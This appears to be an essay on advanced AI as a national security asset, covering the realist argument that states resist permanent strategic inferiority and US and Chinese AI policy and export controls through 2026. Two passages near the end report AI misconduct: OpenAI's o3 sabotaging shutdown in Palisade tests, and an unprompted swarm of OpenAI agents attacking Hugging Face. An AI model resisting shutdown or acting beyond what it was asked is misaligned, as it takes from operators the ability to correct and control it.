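# Advanced AI as a national security capability and why states resist permanent strategic inferiority

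## What the argument about permanent inferiority says

A national security capability is anything a state can use to protect itself against other states or to coerce them, such as an army, an intelligence service, a shipbuilding industry, or a nuclear arsenal. Governments have begun to count frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, among these capabilities. It matters to them in large part because of what may come after it. Several companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled humans at most cognitive work. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

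A state that had advanced AI while its rivals did not might gain so much power that they could never catch up. Many strategists argue that no rational state would accept such permanent inferiority, and they apply the argument mainly to the United States and China. If they are right, a mutual limit, meaning a restriction on developing or using AI that two or more states accept together, will fail whenever it leaves one party permanently behind another. But the same fear could lead a state to want a limit, to keep its rival from pulling ahead.

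### Being behind and being behind for good

Strategic inferiority is a gap in power large enough that the stronger state could coerce the weaker one on matters of survival or independence. It is narrower than merely trailing another state, which most states do in most areas and accept. Strategic inferiority becomes permanent when the weaker state can no longer reverse it by its own efforts.

Suppose a town has two bakeries, and one sells half as much bread as the other. Its owner is behind, but she can hire a better baker, change her prices and try again next year. Now suppose the larger bakery buys the only flour mill in the district. The smaller one stays open and may even sell more bread than before, but its owner now pays whatever her rival charges for flour. The rival can charge enough that she never saves the money for a mill of her own, and can decide whether she stays in business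 at all.

Writers on AI often call the leader's position in this relationship a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also covers duration. The holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and can keep that position indefinitely.

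This standard is very hard to meet. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Nuclear weapons are not enough either, since a state that can destroy its rival cannot necessarily rule it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (an AI entrepreneur), describes a lower level of superiority. It calls this level "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, and distinguishes it from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence and leaves rivals subject to the holder's will.

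A state can be permanently inferior to one other state without anyone dominating the world. The argument therefore assumes less than Bostrom's definition requires, and evidence that world domination is unattainable would weaken the argument but not refute it.

### Anarchy, relative gains and the security dilemma

States have no higher authority to appeal to, a condition that scholars of international politics call anarchy. The term does not imply disorder. Kenneth Waltz built his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on this assumption and one other, that states want above all to survive. As John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz deduced from the two that states will care a great deal about their place in the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals. Waltz also held that a state's first concern is to maintain its position,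 not to gain as much power as it can. On that view, a state in second place will try hard not to fall further behind but need not insist on being first.

A state may refuse a deal that would benefit it because another state would gain more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this realist argument against liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, who held that institutions can help states cooperate despite anarchy. The institutionalists saw cheating as the main obstacle. Grieco replied that states also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival, because a partner that gains more may later be a stronger enemy. Suppose a state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is the other side's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. If it would gain 6 and the other side 10, the deal is worth 6 − 4k, and the state refuses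 once k rises above 1.5. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less among more than two. A contest with two clear front-runners is close to the two-state case, where this concern matters most.

The security dilemma arises because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended. Frontier AI can likewise serve both defense and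 attack, since a model that finds vulnerabilities in a state's own networks can find them in other networks. AI capability is also harder to measure than a fleet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments looking at the same systems may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

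### The argument step by step

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI could give the state that holds it power over states that lack it.
2. The gap could become irreversible.
3. Nobody can guarantee how the stronger state will behave.
4. The stronger state's own promises are not credible.
5. So a state that expects to fall behind for good will race to catch up, sabotage its rival's projects, or reject any limit that fixes its place.

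To support the first premise, Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that AI might make possible: a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure all at once, sensors that reveal the position of submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. They add that superintelligence would speed up all later military research, so its owner would gain many new weapons.

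The second premise depends on AI taking over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and the first state to start might keep its lead for years or indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive after such a take-off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage in which he says this as typical of this school.

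Both premises are speculative. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, partly because its holder would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level. The argument still applies if the premises are false, as long as a government believes them or thinks them likely enough to act on. That government may be working from poor information.

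The third premise restates anarchy, and the fourth follows closely from it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observed that states cannot give a higher authority final control over their conduct, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their word. Jervis noted that leaders who sincerely favour the existing order cannot bind their successors to it. A large shift in power makes this worse, because a state that will be much stronger later cannot easily promise now to leave that strength unused. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

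Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders would consider sabotage or attacks on datacentres if their nation's survival would otherwise always be at risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect states to consider sabotage and military strikes to avoid what they call "AI-enforced subservience".

### A strong claim and a weaker one

The four premises show that permanent inferiority would be dangerous, but the conclusion also depends on resistance being less dangerous, which they do not show. Some versions of the argument make the strong claim that no rational state accepts permanent inferiority. Others make the weaker claim that states usually do not accept it when they have the means to resist and no guarantee of how the stronger state will treat them.

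Let L be what the weaker state would lose if the leader exploited a permanent lead. Let p be the probability of that loss if the weaker state does nothing, and q the probability if it resists. Let R be the expected loss from resisting itself. Then resistance is worthwhile only when (p − q) × L is greater than R. The strong claim requires this to hold for every state in every case. It would hold if resistance always lowered the probability of the loss at least a little, and if L were so large that even a slight reduction outweighed any possible R. But for a state facing a nuclear-armed leader, R includes some chance of nuclear war, so it may exceed the expected loss that resistance would prevent.

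The probability p may also be small. Patell and Guest name three things a rival might doubt: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival put these at 50, 50 and 20 per cent, each assuming the previous ones hold, p would be 5 per cent. Even resistance certain to succeed would then be worth no more than a twentieth of L. These figures are invented, but they show how a government could take the danger seriously and still decide to wait, especially if it expected the lead to be temporary.

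L also varies between states. Jervis notes that losing sovereignty harms a state less when the two countries have compatible ideologies or a common culture, or when the losing side's citizens expect to gain economically. An ally of the leader may reasonably judge that it has little to fear. Officials within one government can also disagree about L. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

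The strong claim therefore looks too strong, since a single rational state that accepted permanent inferiority would refute it. Its defenders could call every such state irrational, but then we could learn nothing from the claim about how states behave. The weaker claim includes the conditions that make (p − q) × L large and C bearable, and we can test it against what states have done in inferior positions. Even writers who take the danger very seriously mostly keep to the weaker claim. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "some leaders may turn to preventive action", which is much weaker than saying that all must.

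### How the same fear can block a limit or motivate one

Jervis analysed the problem with two games. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by breaking the bargain while the other keeps it. The rankings below apply both games to AI, from 1 for the outcome a government likes best to 4 for the one it likes least.

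| Outcome for a government | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states keep to a limit | 1 | 2 |
| It builds while its rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both build | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back while its rival builds | 4 | 4 |

In both games, the worst outcome for a state is to restrain itself while its rival does not, and fear of inferiority is fear of that outcome. Jervis thought this fear was the strongest force driving the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Similarly, a government that could not survive being cheated will reject a limit that its rival might secretly break. It also has reason to reject a limit that both sides would obey but that freezes an existing gap, such as a rule holding each state to the computing power it has today.

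But Jervis also observed that each player would like the others to lose the power to defect, and would give up its own if they lost theirs. A follower that expects to lose a race gains from a limit that stops the leader from reaching a permanent advantage. A leader unsure of staying ahead gains too. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win, and that the winner might not be the United States.

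The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt differ in whether a government would rather lead alone or have both sides stop. The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop, can change that preference. A government that thought loss of control likely would see less advantage in building alone and could come to prefer that both sides stop, as in the Stag Hunt. Mutual limits would still need trust or checking, but both sides would want them to work.

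By Mateusz's account, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against racing from two assumptions that its advocates make, that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They infer that a race brings loss of control, war between great powers and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Governments may fail to consider the alternative to racing. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which compared the cases in which Britain built, Russia built, or both did, but left out the case in which neither did.

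Strategists who accept some or all of the premises recommend quite different policies. Some want the United States to keep its lead and reject any limit that would end it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. Patell and Guest explore how a leading state could reassure its rivals that it would not use its strength to threaten their survival. Rendall and colleagues want Washington to put AI safety first, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. States well behind both leaders must choose between building what they can and depending on a stronger partner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a decisive advantage is as likely as the racers suppose, because an AI system that would overwhelm today's rivals might not give one over a competitor only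 slightly behind.

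## How governments came to treat advanced AI as a security asset

The argument about permanent inferiority applies only to governments that think AI affects their security. China and the United States stated that belief in official documents from 2017. By November 2026, the US government had asked developers to submit their most capable models for review before release, had briefly barred foreigners from using two of them, and was limiting how much computing power Chinese companies could rent in other countries.

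### How AI becomes a security matter

AI can affect a state's security through direct military and cyber use, through economic and scientific strength, and through dependence on foreign suppliers.

Governments can use advanced AI directly in weapons, intelligence, cyberattacks and operational planning. In planning, a modest difference in ability may matter a great deal. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes plans that look attractive but have flaws visible only to someone who looks far enough ahead. Suppose a scheme for moving supplies looks sound for nine steps and fails at the tenth. A general staff whose AI can reliably look only eight steps ahead will adopt it, and an enemy whose AI can look twelve steps ahead can lure them into doing so.

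Economic and scientific strength works less directly, but it affects every weapon a state might later build. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace, and the United States would still be commissioning submarines that depend on staying hidden. Nobody knows whether AI will speed up science this much. The paper also quotes the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AI could slow science down if it makes good predictions from wrong theories and so keeps those theories in use.

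Private companies pay for most AI development. Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing at about $140 billion. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and in 2025 the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure. A government with access to the results benefits from work comparable in scale to its own defence research, so it has a reason to treat the companies as national assets.

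A state that buys its AI abroad is vulnerable because whoever controls the supply can cut it off or threaten to. A handful of companies design and make the most advanced chips, and most countries get their best models from foreign firms. New technology can also reduce this kind of dependence. The Haber-Bosch process, for example, let Germany make explosives with less imported saltpetre.

### American policy from 2018 to 2025

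The US Department of Defense completed its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary the following February. The department treated AI mainly as a way to do existing military jobs better, and made a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center responsible for spreading its use through the armed forces. The department also warned that Chinese and Russian investment in AI threatened to erode American military advantages.

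The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report in 2021. The commission wanted more federal research money, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and closer ties between the military and AI companies, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the industry. It also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking machines, and set a target of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

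In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the goal of a fixed lead. He said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. The change matters for mutual limits because a fixed lead leaves room for Chinese progress, since both countries can advance while the gap between them stays the same. Seeking the largest possible lead gives relative gains a very heavy weight, because any Chinese progress then counts as an American loss, even when it does the United States no direct harm.

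Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Earlier controls had mostly aimed at particular buyers, such as companies tied to the Chinese military. The October 2022 controls covered the whole country, on the reasoning that a chip sold to a Chinese civilian firm could end up being used by the army. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) explains that in November 2023 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed a loophole by requiring a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was located.

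In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that added AI companies to the assets the state should protect. He directed intelligence agencies to treat foreign spying on American AI developers as a priority threat, and both defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. He also made a civilian institute in the Commerce Department the main contact for developers willing to let the government test their models for security risks.

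In its last days, the Biden administration went further and issued a worldwide rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered chips and, for the first time, the most capable models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving buyers who accepted security conditions access to the best models and to large clusters of chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

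President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the Biden administration's goal of staying ahead of China but changed much of the method. Biden's officials had relied heavily on slowing China down, while Trump's plan put more weight on cutting regulation, building datacentres and power stations, and selling allies complete packages of American chips and models so that they would not depend on Chinese ones. The plan also kept government testing of frontier models for security risks.

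### Chinese plans

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, before any of these American documents. The plan called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition, and set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. It covered industry, public administration and defence, and called for civilian and military researchers to share their results.

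"Intelligentised" warfare is the translation of a Chinese military term for warfare in which AI helps to sense, decide and fight. The government's 2019 defence white paper said it was approaching and would follow "informationised" warfare, which relies on networks and precision weapons. In 2020 the Communist Party's leaders told the armed forces to pursue both at once, along with mechanisation. Procurement records are more concrete than doctrine. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and space assets.

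China's recent civilian plans are mostly about using AI widely. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan combine wide use with self-reliance in core technologies, a goal that American chip controls have made more urgent. Chinese planners therefore seem to worry at least as much about depending on foreign suppliers as about who builds the most powerful model.

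### Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon wrote in a new AI strategy, as quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. In April the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had shown a notable ability to find and exploit serious software flaws, to about 50 organisations. The law firm A&O Shearman thinks this release and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

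Until then, much official concern had been about what AI might do later. Mythos already had a skill that intelligence agencies prize, and a private company was deciding who could use the model.

In May, Trump withdrew an executive order on AI because of concern that it might hurt American competitiveness, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) recounts. He signed a later version on 2 June. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before release. It also gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to devise classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be for the scheme to cover it.

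The order does not legally bind developers. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that taking part is voluntary and that a company needs no approval to release a model. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, points out that because the criteria are secret, officials have some room to widen or narrow the scheme without telling the public. Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, call the order a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off policy. Biden had made a civilian institute the developers' main contact, whereas Trump gave central roles to the Treasury and to an agency that intercepts foreign communications.

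### Export controls on models and chips

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government turned to compulsion. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department require a licence for particular exports without writing a general rule. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The company said officials had given it no specific details of their concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

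The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a service that tracks regulation. Mayer Brown calls the use of export controls on models, and on access to them, unprecedented. The Diffusion framework had covered models, but the government never enforced it. The episode showed how dependent foreign customers were, since a single letter to one American company cut off a service they were using.

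In March, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after contract talks broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). Within about three months, the same government had judged the company's models too sensitive for foreigners, which fits awkwardly with its earlier view that Anthropic was too risky to supply the military.

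The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with Beijing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls on sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and of equivalent or weaker chips. Officials would now judge each licence application separately instead of presuming refusal. The bureau said the change was "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", as quoted by the law firm Finnegan (2026). The government had tightened controls in 2022 for much the same reason, so treating AI as a security asset can evidently lead a government either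 to restrict its sale or to allow it.

On 31 May the bureau reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences. The question was whether Chinese AI firms had been buying advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). But Chinese companies can also use chips without owning them, by renting time on foreign datacentres over the internet. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

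BIS addressed remote access with a rule on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any datacentre, anywhere, that will give companies based in China or some 20 other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

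Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion framework. Its replacement is narrower in that it concentrates on Chinese access and a few suspect countries, but it covers Chinese customers' use of datacentres in any country.

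The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The news report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) gives two reasons for the timing that have little to do with AI strategy. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and Trump often makes threats over technology before meeting Chinese leaders.

### What security practitioners believe

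The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, while several of these events were taking place. Serving or former US government employees made up 87 per cent of the respondents, and the median among them had ten years' service. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked each person more than 70 questions about threats, timelines, warfare and policy.

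| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Top three threats from AI to US security | Misuse by adversaries 72%, automated disinformation 51% |
| Functions that could benefit most from AI | Cybersecurity and defence 78%, intelligence analysis and early warning 73% |
| When AGI-like systems will appear | Median 2032, with 80% expecting them by 2035 |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
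| Effect of AI on US–China escalation risk | Increases it 54%, reduces it 7%, uncertain 27% |
| Balance between speed and safety | Balanced 38%, towards safety 32%, towards speed 29% |
| US pursuit of arms control for AI-enabled weapons | Support 61%, oppose 10%, uncertain 17% |

These practitioners take AI very seriously and expect AGI soon, yet most do not think their country should race. Only 2 per cent would strongly prioritise speed, and only 10 per cent would first develop systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies want to build. Respondents do fear falling behind. They ranked the erosion of American technological superiority by an adversary's AI third among the risks of military AI, after decisions moving too fast for human commanders and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

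The sample probably overrepresents people who are cautious about AI. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and paid $150 to those who finished, and people already worried about AI are more likely to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about its dangers. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against building superintelligence under present conditions, supported the project. Even so, the answers suggest that some people who work on national security and expect powerful AI accept limits.

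The people OpenAI interviewed expressed more uncertainty than fear. Pruet and colleagues name 18 interviewees, most of them current or former security officials and heads of national laboratories. None was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security. Many thought the decisive factor was whether armed forces could absorb the technology, and Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, compared a military that cannot to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Others worried about cyberattacks, shorter decision times and authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance.

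OpenAI has an obvious interest in how such people see AI, because it sells models to governments and needs enormous amounts of computing power, which the paper suggests may become a decisive national resource. The paper also proposes that governments track each country's capacity to run AI models, and it recommends close collaboration with AI companies. One of the 18 interviewees is OpenAI's own chief economist. The paper quotes selected remarks and gives no count of answers, so readers cannot tell how common any opinion was. The interviews are also not fully independent of the survey, because Jack Shanahan, the retired general who used to run the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was one of OpenAI's interviewees and co-wrote the foreword to the survey report.

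### Did capability or lobbying change official minds?

If governments believe they are in a race because companies persuaded them, better information might change their minds, which would make mutual limits easier. But if the belief comes from what AI systems can do, it will probably grow stronger as those systems improve.

Transformer's article argues for lobbying and draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and others. In 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave argued that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages states to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder.

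The article shows companies using China to argue for different things. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, used the Chinese threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and ran Scale AI at the time, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and soon afterwards launched an investment fund, now reportedly managing over $1.5 billion.

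This is good evidence that companies used the race story and profited from it, but weaker evidence that they created it. Transformer itself says American fears of losing an AI race date from the Chinese government's 2017 plan, and the company campaigns it describes came later.

Neither theory in its simple form easily explains the October 2022 chip controls. The US government imposed them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so officials were acting on what they expected AI to become. American chip companies also lost Chinese customers because of the controls, and Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. Transformer, citing reporting by *Wired*, traces the controls to a few officials who had worked together at a Georgetown University research centre and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason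 Matheny, had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. The controls therefore look more like the work of a small group who gained office with a shared view of the future than the result of corporate lobbying. The Georgetown centre was funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had also given OpenAI $30 million. Transformer's article criticises the foundation while disclosing that it is the publication's main funder.

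The models' capabilities explain the events of 2026 better than commercial pressure does. The administration disliked regulation, but it set up reviews of new models within two months of the first Mythos release, even though its president had withdrawn an earlier attempt to do so. Probably no company lobbied for the June directive that shut down Anthropic's best models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that China could surpass the United States militarily if it built powerful AI first, and had urged controls on chips. His company's models then came under the same kind of control. Commercial pressure is easier to see in the design of the policies, such as the choice to make reviews voluntary and perhaps the looser rules for the H200.

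Mythos, though, demonstrated skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. That supports the first premise of the argument about permanent inferiority, that AI gives power to the state that has it, but it does not show that a gap could become irreversible. That belief reached Washington earlier and by a different path. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT appeared: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first state to build it would gain lasting dominance. Think tanks, foundations and company leaders did much to spread these ideas, which no model has yet tested.

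## The case for keeping a lead and refusing limits that would cost it

Many Americans who fear permanent inferiority conclude that the United States must stay ahead and refuse any mutual limit that would end its lead. They disagree about what the lead is for. President Trump and some strategists want it for the power it brings and see little use in slowing down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants it partly so that American companies can slow down without falling behind, because he thinks AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it.

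### Rejecting limits outright

In September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slower pace, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Taken literally, these statements mean that no benefit from cooperation could make up for coming second. Trump also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *'Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI'*, which implies that a limit would bring little benefit anyway. A president who holds both views has no reason to slow down.

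*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) is by Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that AI does not suit this approach. It is a general-purpose industrial capability, and states compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, engineers and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see the same machines running in both cases.

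They also expect China to cheat. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, they write, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements. And because China is behind in models and chips, it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

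Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud access and talent, while developing AI as fast as possible itself. They cite estimates that put the half-life of Western control over these inputs at five to ten years. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the middle of the paper, where much of this argument appears, and that they edited what it wrote.

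An equal slowdown helps the follower only if the follower cheats. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and both countries halve their speed. The gap in capability stays the same, and China now needs 14 months to reach the current American level. A ceiling on capability would erase the lead even if both sides obeyed, because American companies would stop at the ceiling and Chinese companies would reach it seven months later. Someone who wants to keep the lead therefore has good reason to refuse a ceiling, but has good reason to refuse an equal slowdown only if they expect cheating or cannot rule it out.

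Dodge and Hochberg doubt that a treaty could be enforced, citing chip smuggling and Chinese organisations that rent restricted chips through cloud services. But their own policy of denying China chips depends on controlling the same chips. They could reply that an embargo still slows China somewhat even if some chips get through, whereas a treaty that one side evades slows only the side that obeys it. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the United States would keep obeying the treaty after discovering the evasion.

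Dodge and Hochberg say less about what going as fast as possible might do to the United States. They describe tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in seven runs out of 100, and in 79 when it was not given that instruction. Dodge and Hochberg cite this as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading. They do not weigh it against their advice on speed, although a model that resists its operators would be a problem for whichever country built it.

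### Amodei's case for a lead that buys time

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) starts from that danger. Amodei says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

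When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability and they used the time well.

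*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He writes that Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies are trying to avoid, and that if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. So democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, quotes his conclusion, which is to keep the lead "as large as possible".

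Amodei's plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access much like an employee's, and check that it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where current law is an obstacle. The United States and its allies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments. By Kumari's account, Amodei wants any such agreement to be either strongly verified or narrow enough that a breach would not give the cheater an existential military advantage. He thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI would be much harder to achieve, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous.

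Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, Amodei would accept some mutual limits. But he has a commercial interest in how governments pursue the lead. Controls that hold back Chinese developers hold back competitors of Anthropic, which was preparing to go public when he wrote the essay. Anthropic had already argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage.

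### What a lead of seven months can pay for

A leader can accept some delay and still stay ahead. Let G be the lead in months, D the delay the leader accepts, and F any delay to the follower. The remaining lead is G − D + F, and if it is negative, the follower is ahead.

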